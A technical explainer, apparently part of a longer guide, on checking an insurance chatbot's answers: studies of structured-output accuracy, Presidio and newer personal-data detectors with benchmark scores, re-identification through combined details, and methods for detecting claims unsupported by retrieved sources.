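The models read transcripts of the documents and meetings, so these figures do not measure how well they process images or audio. An output with several fields can be wrong in any of them. GPT-5.4 passed schema validation on 99.97% of the Wikipedia questions, but only 48.6% of its outputs matched the reference answer completely.

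In one meeting, the speakers described a product for people aged "15 to 35 years", but a model returned "25 to 35". The insurer's 1500 is the same kind of error, since both values have the right type and look plausible.

Part of the gap comes from strict scoring. "United States" counts as wrong where the reference says "American", and so does a list with the right items in a different order. A more lenient score that credits shared words raises GPT-5.4 from 82.5% to 88.7% on the Wikipedia questions. The lenient score is only 37% on the meetings, so wording does not explain most of the errors there. The researchers turned reasoning off where they could, and their company's own model was among the 21.

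Enforcing the schema did little to improve the accuracy of the values. Singh and colleagues repeated the meeting test on three models with the provider's enforcement switched on, and accuracy changed by −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points. For GPT-5.4, the share of outputs that passed the schema fell from 86.9% to 80.8%, which is another reason to validate enforced output.

Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2026), in *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows*, tested tasks closer to the insurer's, including policy questions whose answers must contain quoted citations. They ran the same model through five Python frameworks and one plain implementation, 5,400 times in all. Three of the frameworks produced almost entirely valid output, with average quality scores of 0.91 to 0.94. The other three set-ups did much worse on both measures, so results can depend on the code that connects an application to a model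 as well as on the model. Many valid outputs still lost marks, especially in policy questions and data extraction, although the scores were automatic and people had not yet reviewed them.

The gap is smaller on easy tasks. Chavan gave 14 short tasks to five small models (0.6 to 4 billion parameters). Constrained decoding made every output valid and raised content scores to between 93% and 100%. Some of the gain came from prices that the models had written as text, such as "$4.98", where the schema required a number.

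However, constrained decoding could not supply missing content. One task required a web search followed by an email. The smallest model generated only the search request, which the schema allowed. Another model generated both requests and got full marks for including every required field, but its email body was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

Document extraction remains hard for stronger models. In *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 filled in a JSON schema from the text of scanned documents. On the hardest set, only 49.0% of the values it gave were correct. Values the software could locate in the document were correct far more often than the rest, which is a reason to match values to their source. *ExtractBench Pro* (2026), a test built from the kinds of documents that existing systems handle badly, was difficult for every system its developers tried.

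### Whether a required format makes answers worse

Requiring a format may itself cause some wrong values. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam and colleagues, 2024) found that models reasoned less accurately when they had to answer in JSON, XML or YAML, and that stricter formats lowered accuracy more. Will Kurt of the software company dottxt replied that year that poor prompts and badly designed schemas had caused the drop.

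Geng and colleagues repeated three of the reasoning tasks with Kurt's prompts and Llama 3.1 8B. None of the four constrained-decoding frameworks they tried did worse than free generation, and the best, Guidance, scored three to four points higher. The benchmark's code is in the Guidance project's repository, so a test by outsiders would be more convincing.

Later work separated the effect of asking for a format in the prompt from the effect of enforcing it during generation, which the early tests had mixed. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested ten models on mathematics, science and logic problems, and on writing. Across the six models with downloadable weights, average accuracy on the problems was 61.5% with no required format, 57.3% when the prompt asked for one, and 55.7% when the software also enforced it. Most of the loss came from the request. Three newer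 commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost almost nothing when the prompt only asked for a format.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. Asking for JSON changed the accuracy of three models by between −5.7 and +3.4 points. Enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3 8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama 3.1 8B, which had gained from enforcement in the test by Geng and colleagues. The effect evidently depends on the task, the prompt and the software as well as the model.

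Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, offer a proof that enforcement alone should do no harm. Hold the prompt and the model's reasoning fixed, and let *Y* be the correct answer in the required format. At each token of *Y*, the software divides the model's probability by *Z*, the total for the allowed tokens, which is never more than 1. Over the whole answer,

constrained probability of *Y* = *P*(*Y*) / (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × … × *Z*ₙ) ≥ *P*(*Y*)

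so blocking other tokens can only make *Y* more likely. In their tests on open models, constrained decoding matched or beat free generation when the prompt and the expected format were the same. The gains were largest, up to 17.4%, when the schema also narrowed the possible answers, for example to exactly four letters.

The proof holds only if the schema allows the correct answer and the reasoning stays the same, which it may not if the model has to reason inside the JSON. In the proof, a correct answer in the wrong notation also counts as an error. Turning "89,000" into 890000 therefore does no damage by that standard, because the first breaks the required format and the second is the wrong number. But a person would have understood "89,000" correctly and now gets a figure ten times too high.

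The size of the schema matters too. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, asked for a long JSON object that restated the problem, listed the known values and verified each step. On hard mathematics problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at about 89%. Haiku's drop seems to contradict Lee and colleagues' result for the same model, but their schemas were much simpler, and Fan attributes most of the drop to answers cut off by the length limit. GPT-4o mini lost 28 points even with a limit four times as high.

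Fan's worst result came from forcing GPT-4o mini to answer through a function call, which some guardrail frameworks use to get structured data. The model's accuracy was 10%, compared with 60% in free text, because it filled in the function's fields without working through the problem first.

Letting the model reason before it formats the answer recovers most of the loss. Lee and colleagues had models answer freely and then convert the answer to the required format, which takes a second call to the model. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and reduced it in two. In Fan's tests, reasoning before writing the JSON raised Haiku 4.5's score from 54% to 82%.

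A simpler option is to put a free-text reasoning field at the start of the schema. *Prove What You Can* (2026) did this for logic problems and found no apparent loss of accuracy compared with ordinary step-by-step answers. Its software did not enforce the format when the provider had no JSON mode, and it re-asked once if a reply did not parse. Only 34 of 4,085 replies needed re-asking.

The insurer's assistant mostly has to copy a figure, so a required format probably harms it less than it harms a model solving mathematics problems. But its schema puts the quotation last, so the model gives an amount before writing out the sentence that states it. If `quote` came first, the model would write "€1,200" as part of the quotation and could then refer to it when filling in the amount. None of these studies tested that change, but it needs no extra call and is easy to try on a sample of real questions.

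## Finding and redacting personal data

Anna Berger's name passes every format check, because the `answer` field accepts any text of up to 300 characters. To catch it, the insurer needs software that recognizes names in ordinary sentences. The analyzer in Presidio, an open-source toolkit, finds personal data and gives each match a type, a position and a confidence score. Presidio's anonymizer then edits the text at those positions.

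### One sentence through Presidio

Suppose the stray claim note held more than a name, and the assistant copied most of it into an answer:

> Anna Berger (policy 48213) received €1,500 in account DE89370400440532013000 within 30 days.

The analyzer runs a set of recognizers, which Presidio's guide describes as rules, machine-learning models or a mixture of both. A pattern recognizer uses a regular expression, a compact description of the shape of a piece of text. An IBAN, the international format for bank accounts, starts with two letters and two check digits. Other reference codes can have the same shape, so the recognizer also calculates a checksum. The standard method moves the first four characters to the end, replaces each letter with a number (D becomes 13 and E becomes 14) and divides by 97. A valid IBAN leaves a remainder of 1:

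370400440532013000131489 mod 97 = 1

A random string of the right format passes this test only about 1% of the time, so the checksum removes nearly all accidental matches. But a model may copy an account number with one wrong digit. The number then fails the checksum, and a recognizer that accepts only valid numbers will leave it in the answer with its other 21 characters correct.

According to its list of supported types, Presidio verifies payment card numbers and IBANs with a checksum, but not US passport or Social Security numbers. It identifies those by their pattern and the surrounding words.

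Names have no fixed pattern, so Presidio finds them with named-entity recognition, in which a trained model labels the people, places, dates and organisations in a text. The default model comes from spaCy, an open-source language-processing library. It should label "Anna Berger" as a person, and will probably label "30 days" as a date because Presidio's date type includes periods of time.

No ready-made recognizer knows the insurer's policy numbers, so the insurer has to write one. Five digits are a weak clue, since a German postcode also has five. Presidio's *Example 6* handles the same problem with US zip codes by giving the pattern a score of only 0.01 and listing context words that raise it. If *s* is the original score and a context word appears nearby, then by default

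new score = the larger of *s* + 0.35 and 0.4

With "policy" as a context word, 48213 scores 0.4, while a postcode elsewhere in the answer stays at 0.01. The default mechanism compares single words, so matching a phrase such as "claim reference" would need custom code.

Presidio's default threshold is 0, so the analyzer would return the postcode as well. NeMo Guardrails, which can run Presidio as a rail, uses 0.2, so it would return the policy number but not the postcode. A sample configuration from NVIDIA sets the threshold to 0.6. An insurer that copied it would release every policy number, even those next to the word "policy", without any warning.

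### Replacing, masking and restoring

The anonymizer applies an operator to each match. Here is what the main ones in Presidio's guide do to the account number:

| Operator | Text after the edit | Can someone recover the original? |
|---|---|---|
| replace | `<IBAN_CODE>`, or a value the developer chooses | Only with a separate record of the replacements |
| redact | Nothing | No |
| mask | `******************3000` | No, but the last four digits remain |
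| hash | 64 letters and digits (with SHA-256) | Sometimes, by guessing |
| encrypt | Unreadable text | Yes, with the key |

Hashing always turns the same input into the same output, unless the software mixes in a random or secret value. Without one, anybody who suspects that a hash stands for "Anna Berger" can hash that name and compare the results. A computer can also recover a hashed nine-digit number by trying all one billion possibilities.

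If the developer specifies nothing, Presidio replaces each match with its type. The answer becomes:

> `<PERSON> (policy <POLICY_NUMBER>) received €1,500 in account <IBAN_CODE> within <DATE_TIME>.`

A browser may treat `<PERSON>` as an unknown HTML tag and display nothing, so the customer would see a sentence with missing text. Escaping the angle brackets or choosing other replacement text avoids this.

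Recognizers sometimes mark different start and end points for a match. When one match lies inside another, the anonymizer uses the longer one, even if its score is lower. When two matches partly overlap, it replaces both and joins the results, so "George Washington Square Park" can become a person placeholder followed by a location placeholder. If the model labels only a first name, the surname stays in the text, and counting a result like "`<PERSON>` Berger" as a successful redaction would overstate how well the system works.

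Plain placeholders also make a text about several people hard to follow. A sample in Presidio's documentation numbers the placeholders, so that `<PERSON_1>` refers to the same person throughout, and keeps a table linking each number to a name.

Such a table also makes the edit reversible. LangChain's *Reversible data anonymization with Microsoft Presidio* describes a component that swaps real values for invented ones, lets the application call a model, and then puts the originals back. The answer can therefore include the customer's name without the model's provider receiving it. Restoring the name depends on the model repeating the invented value. If the model shortens "John Doe" to "Mr Doe", an exact lookup won't find a match.

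Restoring names can also undo the protection. Suppose the insurer uses one table to map placeholders to real names in both the customer's question and the retrieved passages. If the model writes "as `<PERSON_2>` did", the software may replace the placeholder with Anna Berger, a name from one of the passages. The application should restore only values from the customer's own message or record. A check for other people's data also has to consider the text as it will read after restoration.

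### Checking answers instead of prompts

Many applications run Presidio on prompts to keep personal data from a model provider. Thoughtworks (2025), a software consultancy, reports that its teams have used Presidio with language models in companies with strict data-sharing rules. Removing a name from a prompt rarely hurts if the model can answer without it, but redacting the answer may remove personal data that the reader is entitled to see.

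If Anna Berger asks where her money went, she needs to see the account number. Other customers need the insurer's phone number, its office address and perhaps the name of the person handling their claim. The application therefore has to check each item Presidio detects against the logged-in customer's record and a list of the insurer's contact details. It can release items found in either and redact the rest.

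Names can be unreliable for that comparison because the record may say "Anna Berger" where the answer says "Ms Berger", and two customers may share a name. An exact match on a policy or account number is a safer basis for releasing personal details than a name alone.

The list of types to search for should also differ between inputs and outputs, and NVIDIA's configuration has separate lists and thresholds for each. If the insurer left dates on the output list, a customer who asked how long they have to claim would read "within `<DATE_TIME>`". Removing dates from the list would let dates of birth through, so the insurer could instead write a recognizer that flags a date only when a word such as "born" is nearby.

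With structured output, the personal-data check should run on each text field after parsing. A placeholder in the numeric `amount` field would break the schema, and one in `quote` would stop the quotation from matching the policy. The fix action can apply the redactions, but the edited object then needs validating again.

### Who maintains Presidio

The organisation Data Privacy Stack now hosts Presidio's code on GitHub. omri374, a core contributor to Presidio and core member of that organisation, links to the repository there. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) also credits the toolkit to Data Privacy Stack and notes that Microsoft originally developed it.

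Presidio seems to have moved out of Microsoft's repository in 2026. According to PyPI's *Presidio Analyzer package* page, version 2.2.362 still came from that repository, and piwheels' *presidio-anonymizer* page dates the same version of the companion package to 15 March. Two more releases had followed by 22 July. The documentation is still at a Microsoft address, so developers may read Microsoft's pages while installing software that another organisation maintains. A company that accepts packages only from approved publishers should check its rules before updating.

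### Newer detectors

GLiNER is a family of models that take a text and the names of the types of data to find in it, so a developer can ask for "policy number" or "medical condition" without training a model. Many versions process these labels again with every text, so longer descriptions make each check slower. Hsu and Berlin of Cisco tested two versions adapted for personal data, one from NVIDIA and one from Fastino.

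OpenAI's Privacy Filter is an open-weight model that detects eight fixed categories, including private people, account numbers and secrets such as passwords. OpenAI started with a model that reads text from left to right and changed it so that each token's label can depend on the words on both sides. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, describes 33 possible labels for each token. For each of the eight categories, four labels mark whether the token begins a match, continues it, ends it or forms the whole match. The remaining label means "not personal data". A final step picks the most probable valid sequence of labels, so a match cannot end before it begins.

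General language models can find personal data when prompted to. They are good at listing the personal data in a text but unreliable at counting its character positions, so the software has to search the text for each listed string. If the text says "A. Berger" and the model returns "Anna Berger", the search fails and the name is not redacted. Using another company's model also means sending that company the personal data that the check is supposed to protect.

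Cisco's own detector has only 141 million parameters. It looks only for 12 kinds of structured identifier, such as card, passport and phone numbers, so it would not flag Anna Berger's name. Its advantage is speed. On one NVIDIA graphics card, it took a median of 20 milliseconds per text, compared with 27 for Fastino's GLiNER model, 77 for NVIDIA's and 174 for Privacy Filter.

### What the tests found

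Most studies report an F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* over individual pieces of personal data:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *REDACT*, built a test of 13,427 invented documents in 25 languages, with 51 types of personal data. They varied nine properties, including language, subject, length and how close together the identifiers are. Trying every combination would have taken almost 10.9 million documents, so they planned a much smaller set in which every pair of values occurs at least once, such as Hindi with chat transcripts, or insurance with very long texts.

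A language model wrote the documents and listed the personal data in them, and software located each item. Each item has one label for its form and another for its sensitivity. The most sensitive tier covers dates of birth and information about health, religion, ethnicity, political party, union membership, sexual orientation and crime. Names, account numbers and most other direct identifiers are in the middle tier.

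The researchers ran five detectors on 1,000 of the documents, 40 in each language. In the first column below, a match counts if it has the right type and overlaps the labelled text at all. In the second, it must have exactly the same boundaries.

| Detector | F1, any overlap | F1, exact | Recall on the most sensitive tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.195 | 0.145 | 0.07 |
| GLiNER | 0.320 | 0.293 | 0.42 |
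| Privacy Filter | 0.512 | 0.171 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.597 | 0.558 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.636 | 0.602 | 0.77 |

Presidio found only 7% of the most sensitive items, against 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Much of that gap comes from kinds of data that Presidio has no recognizer for. Its list has a type for nationality, religion and political group, but none for illnesses, allergies or criminal offences. The list also includes national identifiers for 11 countries, but not for Germany, France or Japan.

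Presidio also missed most incomplete identifiers, such as initials or the last four digits of an account. It found 2% of them, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 84%. Pattern recognizers miss four-digit fragments because these have neither the expected length nor a checksum. Presidio found 7% of the items that the benchmark calls obfuscated, but that figure matters less for an output check because the group includes text that is already masked, such as "[NAME]".

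Two people checked 510 of the labels and agreed with more than 99% of them on type and position. They agreed less often on sensitivity, at 90.5%, and Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.25. Vats and colleagues warn that invented documents may state someone's religion or illness more plainly than real ones, which would favour the language models. The ranking is probably sound for sensitive details, but the exact recall figures may not carry over to an insurer's answers.

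Uppala tested Privacy Filter on 32 datasets in 14 languages, without training it on any of them, and compared it with Presidio's default set-up and other tools. These are F1 scores on some of the English tests:

| Dataset | Presidio | Privacy Filter | GLiNER | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI4Privacy (invented personal data) | 0.431 | 0.855 | 0.577 | 0.543 |
| Kiji (customer support) | 0.430 | 0.596 | 0.349 | 0.420 |
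| Gretel (finance) | 0.388 | 0.554 | 0.502 | 0.576 |
| SPY (medical) | 0.273 | 0.464 | 0.498 | 0.702 |

Privacy Filter beat Presidio on all of these, but no detector was best in every case. A single tool's results also varied with the type of data. On the customer-support texts, Privacy Filter scored 0.975 for email addresses but only 0.394 for people's names, which differ more from country to country.

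The balance between misses and false alarms also varied. On the medical texts, Privacy Filter had a recall of 82% and a precision of 32%, so for every 100 real identifiers it would find 82 and wrongly flag about 170 other pieces of text. On the financial texts, its precision was higher, at 64%, but its recall was 49%, so it missed about half of the personal data.

Privacy Filter did very badly on names in some other scripts, with F1 scores of 0.04 for Persian and 0.03 for Ukrainian. Part of the reason may be that the texts came from general collections of news and encyclopedia writing, while the filter is designed to protect private people rather than politicians and footballers. But it scored 0.40 on English texts from the same collection, so the difference between languages is real. An insurer with Ukrainian customers should test it on Ukrainian answers before relying on it.

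Uppala also found that training a smaller model, XLM-RoBERTa, on about 500 labelled examples was enough to beat Privacy Filter on AI4Privacy. In French, German and Spanish customer support, 100 examples were enough. The comparison favours XLM-RoBERTa, though, because Uppala counted any overlap as a match for it but required exact boundaries from Privacy Filter. On REDACT, switching from exact boundaries to any overlap raised Privacy Filter's score from 0.171 to 0.512. XLM-RoBERTa also had the advantage of training on examples that followed the same labelling rules as the test.

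### Why one tool gets such different scores

Datasets differ in what they label as personal data. According to Hsu and Berlin, the SPY dataset labels identifiers only when they belong to the person who wrote the text. If a patient names a doctor, a detector that flags the name loses precision. This labelling rule may explain some of Privacy Filter's false alarms on the medical texts. It also makes SPY a poor guide for the insurer, whose main worry is personal data about people other than the customer.

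Combining datasets does not make their labelling consistent. PIIBench, a benchmark that Jha published in 2026, merges ten English datasets and translates their more than 80 labels into a single set of types. Hsu and Berlin point out that this renames the labels but does not change the original decisions about what to label. One dataset may have labelled the last four digits of a card or a company's phone number, while another may have ignored both.

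Hsu and Berlin relabelled two existing datasets to measure how much these decisions matter. They wrote a detailed definition for each of their 12 identifiers and had GPT-5 Mini apply it. Their main rule was that the text must make the type of identifier clear. In five categories of one AI4Privacy dataset (payment cards, driving licences, passports, Social Security numbers and tax numbers), 59–86% of the texts labelled positive in either version were positive only in the original. One was "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!", which was originally labelled as containing a passport number.

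A search for words such as "passport" and their translations supported the new labels. These words appeared in 54.2% of the texts that both versions labelled positive, but in only 0.24% of those that the new version dropped. In the other dataset, NVIDIA's Nemotron-PII, the new labels mostly added items, especially IP addresses inside web addresses.

They then scored the same detector outputs against both sets of labels. Nothing changed between the columns below except the answer key:

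| Identifier (dataset) | Cisco's detector, original labels | Cisco's detector, new labels | NVIDIA's GLiNER, original labels | NVIDIA's GLiNER, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment card (AI4Privacy) | 95.5% | 97.6% | 57.3% | 68.5% |
| Social Security number (AI4Privacy) | 23.7% | 92.3% | 12.6% | 49.4% |
| Tax number (AI4Privacy) | 39.4% | 85.4% | 24.3% | 63.7% |
| IP address (Nemotron-PII) | 99.9% | 98.6% | 99.5% | 72.1% |

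The figures are recall, the share of items each detector found, with its threshold set so that it wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations. Recall for Social Security numbers rose from about 25% to about 90% with Cisco's detector. Recall for IP addresses fell with NVIDIA's model, which was trained on the original Nemotron-PII labels. Those labels did not separately mark IP addresses inside URLs, and the model seems to have learned to skip them.

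Cisco's detector had an advantage under the new labels because its training data followed the same definitions. It still had the highest recall in 9 of the 14 comparisons under the original labels, compared with 11 under the new ones.

The new labels are open to dispute. Hsu and Berlin had two other language models judge samples of the dropped items, and their judgments matched the new labels in 68% and 72% of cases. Some of the remaining items had recognizable foreign formats, such as a Swiss social security number. The rule also suits some purposes better than others. A system that blocks tax numbers but only logs phone numbers must distinguish the two. An insurer that wants no customer's passport number in an answer gains little from a detector that requires the word "passport", since YV9022888 is a leak with or without that word.

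Uppala and the Cisco researchers both report results on "AI4Privacy", but the shared name can mislead because they used different collections from that publisher. OpenAI has also argued that Uppala's version omits valid labels. An AI reviewer confirmed about 10,000 items that Privacy Filter had found but the dataset had not labeled. OpenAI's reported score rose when it stopped counting these items as errors.

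#### Presidio's defaults

Presidio's low scores come mostly from its default settings, which its developers do not present as a finished product. Microsoft's stated goals for the toolkit include adapting it to a particular business. Presidio's evaluation guide says the unmodified version's results in its own test "aren't very accurate". In a second tutorial, changing the configuration raises the F score by about 30%. The guide tells users to test the software on their own data.

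The guide also recommends a different score, F2, which gives more weight to recall:

F2 = 5*PR* / (4*P* + *R*)

Scoring by F2 instead of F1 can reverse a ranking. Privacy Filter had a higher F1 on the financial texts (0.55) than on the medical ones (0.46), but its F2 was higher on the medical texts (0.63, compared with 0.51) because it missed fewer identifiers there.

Uppala used Presidio's built-in recognizers without adjusting them for each dataset, so the results show how Presidio performs before customisation. This is useful to know because some developers never customise it. But the insurer knows the format of its policy numbers, the names of its customers and the languages they write in, and it can build recognizers from all of this. Customisation will help less with illnesses or religion, which follow no set pattern. To detect those, the insurer would need to add a trained model or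 a language model.

Whichever detector it chooses, the insurer should count whole answers as well as single items. If an answer contains *n* identifiers and the detector finds each with probability *R*, independently of the others, then

chance that at least one remains = 1 − *R*^*n*

At 90% recall, an answer containing one identifier leaks it 10% of the time. An answer with three, like the sentence about Anna Berger, leaks at least one 27% of the time.

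### When the remaining details identify someone

Suppose the insurer's detector is perfect, and another customer gets this answer:

> Yes, we cover instruments. We paid a cellist from Freiburg whose cello disappeared on a flight to Oslo.

Even without a name or number, anyone who knows the city's musicians may be able to tell who the person is. REDACT puts details such as a city or a job title in its lowest tier of sensitivity because they are "identifying only in combination". All four of the newer detectors found a smaller share of these details than of the most sensitive ones. Even if a detector found them all, removing every job and place would often make the answer useless.

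The effect of combining details is easy to estimate. If an insurer has *N* customers, and each detail is true of a share *s* of them, then

expected number of matching customers = *N* × *s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*ₙ

In an invented example, a company has 400,000 customers, of whom 1 in 100 lives in Freiburg, 1 in 2,000 is a cellist and 1 in 50 has lost something on a flight. Living in Freiburg narrows the group to 4,000 people, and being a cellist narrows it to two. Adding the lost item reduces the expected number to 0.04, so if one such customer exists, there is almost certainly no other. This calculation assumes that the details are unrelated, but they often go together. For example, a city with an orchestra will have more cellists.

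Replacing the places with `<LOCATION>` removes the first detail and raises the expected number to four. This gives some protection against a stranger, but little against a colleague who remembers the lost cello.

Numbered placeholders can make a person easier to identify. If one sentence says that `<PERSON_1>` plays the cello and another that `<PERSON_1>` lives in Freiburg, the shared number shows that both details describe the same person. Plain `<PERSON>` placeholders would leave some doubt. Details can also build up over several answers. A customer might learn someone's profession from one reply and their city from the next, and a check run on each answer separately would flag neither.

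Unlike an outsider, the insurer can count how many of its customers fit a description. A language model could extract the details that describe another person, and the application could look up how many customers share them and withhold any description that fits fewer than, say, 20 people. Privacy researchers call a dataset *k*-anonymous if everyone in it shares their identifying details with at least *k* − 1 others. The count is reliable only if the model extracts every relevant detail, and it cannot account for what the reader already knows.

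Because of that gap, it is safer to keep other customers' records from reaching the model. If the retrieval step had filtered out the claim notes, the assistant could still have told the customer that the policy covers instruments, but it would have had no information about the cellist.

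## How to check an answer against its sources

The amount in the insurer's answer is still €300 too high after Anna Berger's name is redacted. To catch that mistake, software has to compare the answer with the retrieved passages. The method that takes the least computation is to search the passages for the answer's quotations and numbers.

### Matching quotations and numbers

A quotation check passes if one of the passages contains the quoted text. The software should first standardise spacing and punctuation in both, because a curly apostrophe or a line break can prevent a match. The insurer's quotation passes, but the check misses the wrong amount because it is outside the quotation.

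A number check compares the numbers in the answer with those in the passages. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, take each name, number or noun phrase *s* from the answer and find the most relevant stretch of evidence *e*. If *N* is the set of numbers in a text, then

number overlap = |*N*(*s*) ∩ *N*(*e*)| / |*N*(*s*) ∪ *N*(*e*)|

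The policy sentence contains two numbers, 1,200 and 30. "€1,500" matches neither, so its overlap is 0 and it fails. The correct amount, "€1,200", matches only one of the two, so it scores 0.5. Jia and colleagues combine this score with measures of shared wording and meaning. The insurer could more simply extend its baggage validator, which looks for the amount in the passages, to check every number in the answer.

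When a number search misses an ungrounded answer, it is usually because the number appears in the source but refers to something else. In one of AWS's examples, a bank's documents give 23.99% as the charge for late credit card payments. A customer asks about the card's transaction charge, and the model answers 23.99%. The answer is ungrounded, but a number search would pass it because 23.99% appears in the documents.

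Jia and colleagues look for accidental matches by making small changes to the evidence, such as removing punctuation or the best-matching passage, and keeping the lowest score. Removing the best-matching passage could also lower the score of a correct amount, such as a baggage limit that a policy states only once.

### Splitting an answer into claims

A passage entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the passage is. An entailment check takes a passage and a claim and returns a score for how well the passage supports the claim. The insurer's sentence contains roughly three claims:

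| Claim | Does the policy sentence entail it? |
|---|---|
| The insurer pays up to €1,500 for baggage | No, it gives €1,200 |
| The customer must claim within 30 days | Yes |
| Anna Berger claimed within 30 days | No |

The third claim would pass if the application also supplied Anna Berger's claim note and the note gave the dates. A grounding check tests only whether a source supports a statement, so it does not flag a supported statement for revealing another customer's details.

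*MiniCheck* (Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of 770 million parameters that does this job. It scores a claim *c* against each document *D* separately and keeps the best result:

support for *c* = the highest *M*(*D*, *c*) over all documents

By default, a claim passes if this score is above 0.5. The model does not distinguish between claims the document contradicts and claims it never mentions.

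Tang and colleagues, like Google Cloud, treat each sentence as one claim. In one of their examples, a sentence in an interview summary states that airlines argue weather and labor problems are beyond their control, but experts disagree. The expert in the interview disputes only the part about labor and accepts the part about weather, so the sentence fails even though three of its four facts are correct.

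To teach the model to notice such cases, the researchers had GPT-4 write documents in which each fact depended on two sentences. They then had it write versions without one of those sentences, so the document no longer supported the claim. The final training set had 35,000 examples, 14,000 of them made with methods like this one.

Many systems split sentences into single facts before checking them, which can require many comparisons. In an earlier study, biographies of 110 to 150 words contained 26 to 41 facts each, so checking every fact against five documents took 130 to 205 comparisons. Tang and colleagues found no consistent benefit from splitting. It raised GPT-4's accuracy by 0.3 points and lowered that of their own best model by 1.4, while multiplying the cost by two to four. However, splitting does show which fact failed, which the insurer needs to know to repair the answer.

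Splitting can also introduce errors. If the software reduces "up to €1,200 if you claim within 30 days" to "up to €1,200", the deadline is never checked. In a sentence such as "It also covers cameras", "it" is unclear without context, so some systems first rewrite the sentence to name the policy. Evidence may also be spread over several documents. If one passage gives the €1,200 limit and another gives a €100 excess, neither alone supports a payout of €1,100. Joining the passages before the check solves this if they fit within the model's length limit.

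Vectara, which sells software for answering questions from documents, makes HHEM, a model that scores how well a source text supports a response, from 0 to 1. In its own tests, Vectara counts a response as hallucinated if it scores 0.5 or lower. The score does not show which claim is wrong, but the insurer could narrow it down by scoring the answer one sentence at a time. Vectara's hosted version supports 11 languages, including German, while MiniCheck's developers trained it only on English.

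### How averaging hides a false claim

A system that checks claims separately has to combine the results into a verdict on the whole answer. If an answer has *n* claims with scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the usual formulas are:

share supported = number of claims that pass / *n*

average score = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n*

lowest score = the smallest of *s*₁ to *s*ₙ

Suppose the check gives every true claim 0.97 and the €1,500 claim 0.05, and the insurer releases answers that score at least 0.7:

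| Answer | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Short reply: 2 true claims, 1 false | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| Summary of the policy: 19 true claims, 1 false | 0.92 | 0.05 |

With the average, the insurer blocks the short reply but releases the summary, although both contain the same false amount. The share of supported claims has the same weakness. If the threshold is *t*, an answer with one false claim passes once

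*n* ≥ 1 / (1 − *t*)

so a threshold of 90% allows one false claim in any answer with ten or more.

Microsoft's groundedness service returns a similar figure, the proportion of the text that is ungrounded. If it counts characters, a false 60-character sentence in a 2,000-character summary comes to 3%. The service also returns a yes-or-no field, which is safer to act on.

Using the lowest score catches the false amount however long the answer is, but false alarms add up across claims as they do across validators. At a false-alarm rate of 2% per claim, the check would block about 33% of correct answers that contain 20 claims. One compromise is to require every amount and deadline to pass, and to use the average score for the other claims.

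### Marking the unsupported words

A token classifier takes the passages, question and answer together, and gives each token of the answer a probability of being unsupported. Kovács and Recski (2025), in *LettuceDetect*, describe one that joins neighbouring tokens with probabilities above 0.5 into spans. With invented probabilities, part of the insurer's answer might look like this:

| Token | up | to | € | 1 | , | 500 | within | 30 | days |
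|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The software would return "1,500" as the unsupported span. If the comma had scored 0.45, the software would have returned "1" and "500" separately. An application that edits spans should therefore first extend them to whole words or numbers.

LettuceDetect was trained on RAGTruth, a collection of about 18,000 model answers in which people marked the unsupported words. In one example, the source describes a quartile as splitting off the "lowest 75% (or highest 25%) of data", but the answer has "highest 75%", which the annotators marked. A check that only searches the source for the answer's numbers would not flag those words, because 75 appears in the source.

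The two versions of LettuceDetect, with 150 million and 396 million parameters, are much smaller than most language models. But Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) warn in *Grounding Probes* that such classifiers rely on surface evidence and can miss a fluent paraphrase of something the source never stated. These classifiers also cannot mark missing words. If the assistant gave the right limit but left out the 30-day deadline, every remaining token would have support.

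*Beyond Document Grounding* (Kovács, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version that also checks code, tables and the output of software tools. This small language model writes out each unsupported span and gives it one of three labels. In the insurer's answer, €1,500 would be a contradiction, a promise to pay within a week would be an unsupported addition if the policy gave no deadline, and a mention of a nonexistent section 14 of the policy would be a fabricated reference.

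To make training examples, the researchers had a model propose small errors in correct answers. Software then inserted each error, so its exact position was known. They also had to add missing evidence, because correct code often calls functions defined in other files, and without those files a detector could not tell a real function from an invented one.

The insurer could have the same problem. If the assistant takes a phone number from the developer's instructions but the checker is given only the policy passages, the correct number will look unsupported. The checker needs every source the assistant was allowed to use.

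### Asking a language model

An LLM judge receives the passages, the question and the answer, and is prompted to check whether the passages support every part of the answer. It can return a verdict, a list of unsupported claims or an explanation. For the insurer, it might report that the answer gives €1,500 where the policy gives €1,200. A capable judge can also combine passages and do simple arithmetic, so it could accept a payout of €1,100 calculated from them.

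Some systems ask a judge model a yes-or-no question and use the probability it assigns to "Yes" as a score. Rathmayr and colleagues did this with four open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, asking whether any part of the response was unsupported. The smallest model almost never answered "Yes", so it missed most of the bad answers. Llama 3.1 8B ranked answers worse than chance. The researchers used the same prompt for every model, so these results show how badly an untested judge can fail. Better prompts might have worked much better.

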